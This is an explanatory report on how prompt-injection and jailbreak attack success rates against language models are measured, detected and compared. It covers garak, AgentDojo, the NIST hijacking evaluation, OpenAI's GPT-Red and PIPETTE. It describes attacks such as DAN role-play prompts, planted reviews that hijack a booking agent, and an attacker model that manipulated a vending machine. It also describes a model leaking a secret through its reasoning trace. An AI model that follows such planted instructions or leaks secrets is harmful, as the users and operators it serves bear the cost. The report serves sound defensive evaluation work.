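At the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". A reply would begin normally, then stop at the name, and an error message would replace it. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and prevented it from appearing in responses. It added that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI fixed the problem for "David Mayer" within days, but several of the other names still stopped the chatbot.

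The software replaced the reply with an error. A glitch token, which some users suspected, usually makes a model write the wrong text instead. "David" and "Mayer" are also common names that a model would have seen many times in training. A tester can check for this kind of filter by sending the same request to the model through its API, without the chatbot's surrounding software. If the model then writes the name, the software is at fault.

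OpenAI did not explain the other names individually, but at least two belonged to people about whom ChatGPT had invented serious accusations. In 2023, Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. The same year, Turley, an American law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. OpenAI probably blocked such names to prevent more false claims. If so, it used a filter to hide a gap in the model's knowledge, and the filter also affected everyone else with those names.

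### Attacks and ordinary defects

A blocked name gives an attacker an easy way to interrupt a service. While "David Mayer" was blocked, Goodside showed that the name, printed faintly in an image, could stop a ChatGPT conversation. If the booking assistant had a similar filter, a hotel owner could put a blocked name in a review of a competitor, and the assistant might break off whenever it quoted that review. This attack would not require the model to follow any instruction, so a defence that looks for injected instructions would miss it.

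An attacker could also plant a glitch token in text that an agent reads, to try to make the agent miscopy a username or a product code. Land and Bartolo raise this concern about models that retrieve outside data. Glitch tokens can weaken safety training too. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model and judged 23.4% of the responses unsafe. Replacing the tokens with others that spell the same text reduced this to 6.1%, which is good evidence that the tokens mattered.

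Glitch tokens also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested whether the model could answer a question about the thing named, copy the string exactly and complete a piece of code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. A customer whose surname contains such a token could get a ticket with a name that doesn't match their passport.

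A model can also produce false biographies without an attacker. Answers to other people's questions harmed Hood and Turley, and any curious person might type the six `WhoIsRiley` prompts. AVID files the results under ethics and performance, not security, and those categories fit them better than the term "attack success rate". Defamation can still do more damage than many successful attacks, so a company should not ignore a failure just because it is an ordinary defect.

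Ordinary software can easily prevent some of the damage by copying the customer's name from their account to the ticket, so the booking assistant doesn't need to write it. A glitch token or a filter might still disrupt the conversation, but the name on the ticket would be right.

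## How a success is detected and counted

An attack success rate depends on the detector as well as the model. Garak sent Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct 127 variations of a "do anything now" prompt, which tells the model to play DAN, a character with no rules. One detector counted all 127 answers as failures, while another counted about 65% of them (AVID, 2026, record R0645). The table adds AVID's results on the same probe for Liquid AI's LFM2-24B.

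| Model | Detector | Passed, of 127 | Attack success rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rnj-1 | `DAN` | 0 | 100.0% | AVID R0645 |
| rnj-1 | `MitigationBypass` | 45 | 64.6% | AVID R0645 |
| LFM2-24B | `DAN` | 4 | 96.9% | AVID R0546 |
| LFM2-24B | `MitigationBypass` | 10 | 92.1% | AVID R0546 |

According to garak's documentation, the `DAN` detector records a failure when an answer contains any of three strings that suggest the model is playing the character. `MitigationBypass` records a failure when an answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases, which garak's developers took from ChatGPT conversations. So 45 of rnj-1's answers contained both a DAN string and a refusal phrase. The model may have named the character while refusing to play it, or played it and added a stock refusal phrase. The record gives only totals, so a reader can't tell which happened.

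Neither detector checks for harmful content. The prompts try to stop the model's safeguards from applying to later turns, so a model that plays DAN may not have written anything harmful yet. The choice of detector also affects how the models compare. Measured by `DAN`, they are almost equally weak, but measured by `MitigationBypass`, rnj-1 resisted more than four times as often as LFM2-24B.

### String searches

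A string search is fast, takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. It works well when success means printing an exact string, as with test signatures, but it produces false positives when an answer contains the string without doing what the attacker wanted.

*第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reports nine attacks on a small summarising application that held a made-up secret. Eric ran each attack five times. The attacks told the model to print a marker and reveal the secret. In one run, the model refused to reveal the secret but still printed the marker. A search for the marker would count this run as a success, although the secret never appeared. Eric therefore reported three results separately: whether the marker appeared, whether the secret appeared, and whether a person reading the answer thought the attack had worked.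 A person can also catch an answer that reveals the secret in different words, which a search for the exact text would miss.

Searching for refusal phrases causes a different error, because an answer can be harmless without containing one. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from them. The warning contained no standard refusal phrase, so the search recorded a successful jailbreak.

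Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success can change which attack looks strongest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks on three models. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first under a search for refusal phrases, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under a language-model judge, with 2.7%. When the researchers reviewed 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

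Garak now also has a classifier for refusals, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It should recognise refusals in unfamiliar wording, but it still counts any other response as a failure, so it would probably make the same mistake with those translations.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It can recognise wording that nobody put on a list, but its results depend on the categories and examples its developers chose.

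In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared eight detectors on the same answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. One researcher labelled 1,040 answers to harmful requests that contained an adversarial suffix and judged 48 of them (4.6%) to be successful attacks. The table shows the errors made by three classifiers and by a search for refusal phrases.

| Detector | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Attack success rate recorded |
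|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

The overall attack success rate measured with OpenAI Moderation is close to the rate based on human judgment, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Of the 58 successes it recorded, only 13 were real. It has no category for misinformation, which explains 23 of its misses, and it checks the answer without the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

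Such errors can reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, attacks succeeded at similar rates, on 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A company choosing the safer model would have picked a different one depending on which classifier it used.

The share of correct verdicts can hide poor performance when successes are rare. A detector that never recorded a success would have agreed with 95.4% of these human labels. Wan and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, while the best of the eight detectors, a language-model judge with written criteria, scored 0.81. The human labels came from one person, and another person might have labelled some cases differently.

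Classifiers also do worse on text unlike their training examples, and jailbreaks often produce unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four models trained or designed to judge safety, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against 6,642 human labels. On average, the models did only slightly better than chance. However, another automated judge had already flagged every labelled answer as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The results therefore show that these detectors are unreliable on difficult answers, but don't show how often they are wrong in an ordinary scan.

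Humans judged 5,205 of those flagged answers (78%) harmless. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts. A tester who trusted the original judge would have counted all 5,205 as successful attacks.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. The tester gives it the request, the answer and instructions on what counts as a success, so it is easy to adapt. The judge can interpret an answer's meaning, but it can mistake an answer on the right subject for one that does what the user asked. Davis and colleagues describe a request for ways to mine cryptocurrency secretly on other people's devices. The tested model answered with advice for someone whose own wallet had been hacked, and the judge recorded a success.

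Results also depend on which model acts as the judge. When Davis and colleagues changed only the judge, the measured success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. If the judge gives a score, the cutoff matters too. Wan and colleagues had a judge rate answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

More structured instructions seem to help judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared five judging methods using the same underlying model. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each. On 400 human-labelled answers, it was right 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. JADES's creators also made that set, which might have favoured their method, but JADES came first on a second set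 too. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it recorded there were false.

False alarms matter most when a model is hard to attack. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 5.8% of the failures. It will record a success rate of about 6.7%, and about 85% of the successes it records will be false alarms. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on a model that refuses plainly, but a tester needs to check this before treating a success rate of a few per cent as real.

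In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared garak's default detectors with a language-model judge, Grok-4.1. They ran 25 kinds of attack on three models and scored every answer with both methods. For 22 of the 25, the two methods gave different verdicts on more than 5% of answers. For those 22, they used another model, GPT-5.2, to decide which verdict was right. By that standard, the default detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. The table shows the results for some of garak's modules.

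| Module | Default detectors | Grok-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| `malwaregen` | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| `divergence` | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| `dan` | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| `encoding` | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| `promptinject` | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| `goodside` | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| `glitch` | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| `leakreplay` | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| `latentinjection` | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| `av_spam_scanning` | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The default detectors did better on test signatures and replayed text, where success means producing particular words. Among the modules in the table, they did worst on malicious code, which fits garak's practice of counting any code as a failure. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, whose judgments differed from a human's on 14 of 200 answers. Four of those differences were false alarms on encoded text, where GPT-5.2 classified partly decoded payloads as complete.

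Using Grok-4.1 for every detector added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only the detectors that improved most raised overall accuracy to 88.6% for $1.66, so a tester can keep string searches where they work well.

### Checking what an agent did

When an agent acts, a program can check the result directly. Suppose a hotel owner's review tells a booking assistant to choose an expensive hotel. The assistant might tell the customer that it ignored the review and then book the hotel anyway. A detector that reads only the reply would count the attack as failed, but a program that checks the bookings would find the reservation. AgentDojo scores attacks by checking the results of the agent's actions.

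A state check can find only the changes its author thought to look for. If the assistant also emailed the customer's passport number to the hotel, a check of the bookings would miss it. A check can also count a legitimate action as a failure, such as booking the expensive hotel when the customer wanted it.

A language-model judge can examine the same evidence when nobody has written a program to check it. *SynChain* (2026) used such a judge on records of agents' actions. Human reviewers received the task, the log, the final response and any files the agent had made. They agreed with the judge on 96 of 100 runs, and all four disagreements were false alarms. *SynChain* reports no statistical evidence of systematic bias (p = 0.125). But with only four disagreements, no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold, so the test provides little evidence either way.

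Detectors can also miss text that the model writes outside its visible answer. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent, describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had a secret in its system prompt. Its visible answer was a harmless status message, so a detector that checked only the answer would have found no leak. But the reasoning trace, which some models write before they answer, contained the whole secret, and DeepSeek's API returned the trace with the answer.

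The system prompt had banned the secret only from the final answer, so the model arguably followed it, but anyone who could read the trace could still see the secret. This leak does no harm if the application deletes traces before anyone sees them. If the application logs traces or shows them to users, the tester should scan them too.

### What a small sample can show

A perfect score on a handful of attempts is weak evidence. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage, has a simple upper limit when a test finds no failures in n attempts:

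upper limit = z² ÷ (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With no failures in 6 attempts, as in gpt-oss-20b's results on `WhoIsRiley`, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. With no failures in 256 attempts, as in its results on `HijackHateHumans`, the upper limit is 1.5%. The exact interval, another common method, gives upper limits of 46% and 1.4%.

Garak uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded results and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. According to garak's *Reporting*, it does this only for samples of at least 30. A simple bootstrap is misleading when there are no failures. If all 256 results are passes, for example, every new sample also contains only passes, so the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%.

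Reports also need to define what an interval estimates. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. An attack success rate can likewise describe only the prompts tested or similar prompts in general. The 127 prompts sent to rnj-1 were all variations on one prompt, so even a precise estimate of how often they work would be little evidence of how often other jailbreaks work.

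Most confidence intervals for success rates don't account for detector errors. The 95% Wilson interval for rnj-1's 64.6% on the role-play prompts is about 56% to 72%, well below the other detector's 100%. Garak can adjust for detector errors if someone has measured them, but otherwise it treats the detector as perfect. The measured error rates themselves depend partly on labels from language models.

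### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a scenario after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, the uncertain 97.13% score reported for GPT-6 Sol implies a p of 2.87%. The chance of at least one success is then just over 50% after 24 attempts and about 95% after 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Some prompts work much better than others, and a prompt that has failed ten times is probably one of the weaker ones. In an extreme case, an attack that succeeds 2.87% of the time on average might always work in 2.87% of scenarios and never in the rest. After 24 attempts at each scenario, it would still have succeeded in only 2.87% of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the chance of success varied between prompts, and that it varied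 more when they made the model's answers more random.

The test setup or the attacker can also make attempts depend on one another. At the least random setting, a model may give nearly the same answer every time, so you learn little more from five responses than from one. Many prompts share a template, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers may also learn from earlier failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

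Garak's newer "hit@k" score avoids applying one average p to every prompt. If c of a prompt's n responses are failures, the chance that k responses picked at random include at least one failure is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one failure in five responses, the result is 20% for one response, 40% for two and 100% for all five. Garak then averages the results over the prompts. The calculation requires several responses to each prompt, which AVID's scans apparently did not collect.

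More attempts also give a detector more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. When each request was sent only once, neither a search for refusal phrases nor a language-model judge had counted any successes. With 100 tries, the search counted at least one success for 100% of the requests, and the judge did so for 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so part of the increase probably came from false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

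### Ranking rates from different tests

A higher attack success rate does not necessarily mean a weaker model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They compare the problem to a medical trial, where nobody would conclude that a new drug is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Similarly, a rate after 15 attempts is not comparable with a rate after one.

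The number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack got one. When both could collect at most five, the story attack won by 50 points. The second test also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

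Different tools usually differ in their prompts, attempts and detectors, so a single ranking of their results has no clear meaning. Results from one tool can also mislead if they come from different detectors. AVID reports that rnj-1 passed 95 of 256 attempts on a second role-play probe, an attack success rate of 62.9% by the `MitigationBypass` detector. The first probe's rate was 100% by another detector but 64.6% by `MitigationBypass`, so the two sets of prompts worked about equally well. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, and say that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared.

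Averages over families of attack hide the information a company needs most. In Ubicloud's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100 on standard benchmarks, which included 95.4 for sticking to the facts in a source and 59.0 for resisting prompt injection. The 59.0 is the relevant score for a company that lets an agent read customers' email. The number of probes in each family can also affect the average. In Krishna and colleagues' total, "do anything now" jailbreaks dominated. Averages hide weaknesses outside security too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 54% overall on a maths benchmark but between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

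### Garak's relative scores

Because some probes are much harder than others, garak also compares a model's result with those of other models. garak's *Calibration* describes the reference group as a "bag" of recent models of different sizes, with no more than two from any provider. For each pair of probe and detector, garak calculates a Z-score:

Z = (model's pass rate − average pass rate of the bag) ÷ standard deviation of the bag

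A Z-score of 0 is average for the reference models, and a positive score is better than average. Suppose the reference models pass a probe 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that passes 35% of the time gets a Z-score of +1.5, which garak labels as much better than average, although attacks on it still succeed 65% of the time. On an easy probe, a model that passes 97% of the time may score below average.

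The Z-score is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough. It also depends on the bag of models used for comparison. If garak's developers replace the older models in the bag with stronger ones, a model whose pass rate hasn't changed will get a lower Z-score. The developers prefer models with public weights because these are easier to test, so the bag may not represent the leading commercial models.

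Garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score to a grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. It can also combine the grades into one number. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, it takes the lower of the two grades for each pair of probe and detector, then calculates a harmonic mean for each of the two most important tiers of probes. The first tier's mean counts twice as much as the second's in the combined number. A harmonic mean gives more weight to low grades than an ordinary average does. For grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the ordinary average is 4, but the harmonic mean is 2.5.

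Garak's developers warn that using this number instead of the full report is a security risk. They also advise comparing it only between scans that use the same version and configuration, since newer versions will probably give lower scores.

### What a usable report states

For the travel company to act on a test of its booking assistant, the report needs to state:

- the target, including the model's version and whether the test covered the company's system prompt, filters and tools
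- the settings, such as how random the answers were and how much reasoning the model could do
- the prompts, with the name and version of each probe
- the number of prompts and of responses to each, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios
- the detector, with any cutoff and, for a language-model judge, its version and instructions
- the confidence interval, and whether it allows for prompts that share a template and for detector errors
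- performance on normal tasks, with and without the attacks

Wan and colleagues also recommend checking the detector against a small sample of human labels, and trying more than one detector when comparing models or attacks. The sample should include answers the detector did not count as successes, because labelling only the recorded successes would reveal false alarms but no misses. Garak saves every prompt and answer, so a tester can run these checks without repeating the scan, but someone who has only AVID's published totals can't.

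Performance on normal tasks is the easiest measurement to leave out. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, and only three measured whether the model was still useful.

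## Fixed prompt sets compared with attackers that adapt

Most of garak's probes are fixed prompt sets, which the scanner sends unchanged to every model. An adaptive attacker is a person or model that revises its attack after seeing how the target responds. The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed all 256 attempts of garak's `HijackHateHumans` probe, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search hijacked an agent built on that model in 37 of 40 tasks.

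Adaptation explains only part of that difference. The agent had tools and read planted instructions, while garak's probe sent typed instructions to a bare model. He and colleagues also picked 40 tasks on which simpler attacks had hijacked another model. Five stored attacks on the same agent across 420 tasks already had an average success rate of 47.3%. A perfect score on one fixed set may not even predict the score on another fixed set.

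### What a fixed set does well

Fixed prompt sets need fewer runs than adaptive attacks. He et al. calculate that running their two adaptive searches on all 420 tasks would take up to 209,160 runs of the agent for each version tested, so they used only 40 tasks. A single stored attack needs 420 runs to cover all 420 tasks.

Fixed prompt sets are repeatable, so they are good at catching regressions (faults that an update introduces or brings back). Suppose a travel company rewrites its booking assistant's system prompt, and failures on the same 500 test prompts rise from 10 to 60. The test prompts haven't changed, so the new system prompt is the likely cause. If the company had used an adaptive attacker, the attacker might just have been luckier the second time.

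A new version can improve in some respects and regress in others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested jailbreaks, found that robustness had risen in some cases and fallen in others, depending on the category of harm. It recommends testing every version in every category instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

A failure on a public prompt is also more informative than a pass, because it shows that an attacker can succeed just by copying and pasting, while a pass shows only that this particular prompt didn't work.

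### Why scores improve faster than security

Once a set of prompts is public, developers can train models on it or write filters that recognise it. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular prompt sets for relying on old, repetitive templates that many defensive models have learned to recognise. A filter that looks for words such as "ignore" can score well on these sets while missing new attacks. It may also block a customer who asks the booking assistant to ignore their last message because they now need two rooms.

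Fixed sets also omit many current attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) says that standard benchmarks are valuable because they are reproducible, but that they don't always include the attacks people share on online forums, which may be spread over several messages or combine several tricks.

A stored attack can stop working on newer models even if nobody trains on it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed human-written attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. None worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. When an automated attacker wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% succeeded. The original attacks had been aimed at older models, so their failure showed that GPT-5.6 resisted those attacks, but not that the scenarios were safe.

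The jailbreak study found a similar gap. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts using fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the strongest adaptive search got harmful answers to 11.5% of requests from Opus 4.8 and 6.1% from Fable 5. The fixed campaigns' success rate is per attempt, while the search's is per request and allows for several revisions of the attack. But the search usually needed only one or two rounds of revision, so persistence alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

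Falling attack success rates on fixed prompt sets still reflect some improvement. A model that resists every published attack is safer from people who only copy those attacks, and there are probably many such people.

### The NIST hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which directly compares old and new attacks. The tests, run in AgentDojo, targeted an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

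Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace applications. They tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three groups of applications, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment.

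Because the red-teamers set some tasks aside for testing, they can't have reached 81% just by tailoring the attack to those tasks. But the model may still have been safer than its predecessor, which the old attacks had hijacked much more easily. To compare the two fairly, the red-teamers would have had to develop new attacks for the older model as well.

The institute also tested what happens when an attacker can retry. It chose five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been close to 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed consistently.

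Success rates also varied between goals. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, but the file theft succeeded much less often. CAISI argues that such a damaging attack deserves attention even at a low success rate. Even a fixed set needs maintenance. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and add goals for risks the original set didn't cover.

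Later work, including *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), has found that published defences that stop most stored attacks are often much weaker against adaptive attackers.

### GPT-Red

Human red-teamers take time to develop attacks for each new model. On July 15, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections automatically. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its further training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

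OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defender models against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe a repeated cycle:

1. The training software picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as one that involves reading email. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, sees what happens, revises them and submits one.
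3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
5. The software adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks. Training against many defenders, each with different weaknesses, made the attacks more varied. Attacks that succeeded on one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight.

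In the copy of the competition arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on any of those scenarios, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026). Part of its advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that ability and much better with it.

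The human figure of 13% may reflect a typical attack, since the paper describes the comparison in terms of average attack success rates. It probably isn't the share of scenarios in which any human succeeded, because participants in the original competition beat even Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, at least once in 35% of scenarios. If the 13% does reflect a typical attack, GPT-Red's lead over the whole group of competitors was smaller than the difference between the two percentages.

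GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft scenarios, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easier ones but kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress.

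OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Resistance to fake chain-of-thought, one family of direct attacks, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that the improvement didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

### What a low rate against GPT-Red shows

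The 0.05% is an average over the attacks that GPT-Red produced. Suppose one in 2,000 of those attacks uses a technique that always works, and the rest never work. The attack success rate would be 0.05%, but an attacker who used only that technique would succeed every time. The rate also doesn't cover techniques that GPT-Red never tries. Training on GPT-Red's attacks makes this more of a problem, because it removes the weaknesses GPT-Red is good at finding and may leave others.

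OpenAI's own tests show how much the choice of attacks matters. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some datasets and all of agentic coding. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6's final resistance rates ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since the researchers say noise in the tests sometimes makes a perfect score impossible, but the failure rates are still far above 0.05%.

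*Climbing the Hill* (2026) also provides some outside evidence. It tested an independently trained attacker that had never trained against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the attacker succeeded in 2.9% of cases with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. The paper calls this a weak attack, so Sol's resistance seems to extend beyond GPT-Red. But a low rate can rise sharply once an attacker trains against its target. On GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, such training raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%.

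In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections succeeded slightly less often against Terra (3.32%) than against Sol (3.77%), according to TechRepublic. At 3.32% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 29% of the time. The outside test used different tasks, so its 45% isn't strictly comparable with this 29%, but a buyer who read only the 3.32% would probably not have expected either figure.

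An adaptive attacker that fails completely may be a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes an attempt to test its defence with PISmith, a tool that trains a model to write injections. PISmith never received a signal that distinguished better attacks from worse ones, so it could not learn. The researchers declined to present the failed runs as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to stored attacks.

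OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on image attacks, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say its arena result doesn't make it better than humans in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. But the arena tests left out the safeguards around the model, so attacks look more successful than they would be against a real product. OpenAI calls robustness "far from solved" and plans to keep using human and outside testers, layered safeguards and monitoring.

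### PIPETTE and the larger set of attacks

Training a model on successful attacks should help more if the attacks are varied. He et al. tested this with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to generate injections. They ran each tool on 560 tasks against the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

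They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both on 40 different tasks, using one stored attack and two adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. None of these attacks had been in the training. In the worst of the three results for each copy, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

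The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked in the worst case. Its last column shows the results of training on attacks collected by their own system, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
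|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, as Zorz (2026) stresses in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if the two results came from independent samples. Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more conclusive, but the paper gives only totals.

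The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make the defence worse. It compares two trained copies of the model with each other, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks made the model easier to hijack than it was before training.

### Rewordings of the same attack

He and colleagues think that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few strategies. A tool that finds a working strategy can keep earning rewards by reusing it across tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on an attack's wording rather than its strategy. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. A model trained on thousands of these attacks may learn to resist only the few strategies behind them.

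To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each attack worked, then grouped the descriptions into a catalogue of strategies. Another model scored, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), how well the catalogue explained a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. If a tool kept discovering relevant strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages.

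This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has checked the scores against human judgments, and the two tools' collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

PIPETTE adds a reward for new strategies:

bonus = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so the tool earns nothing for a new idea that doesn't work. A successful rewording of a known attack earns almost nothing, because the catalogue already covers it. The software regularly adds new strategies to the catalogue and keeps the old ones, so the tool can't earn the bonus again by reusing an earlier strategy.

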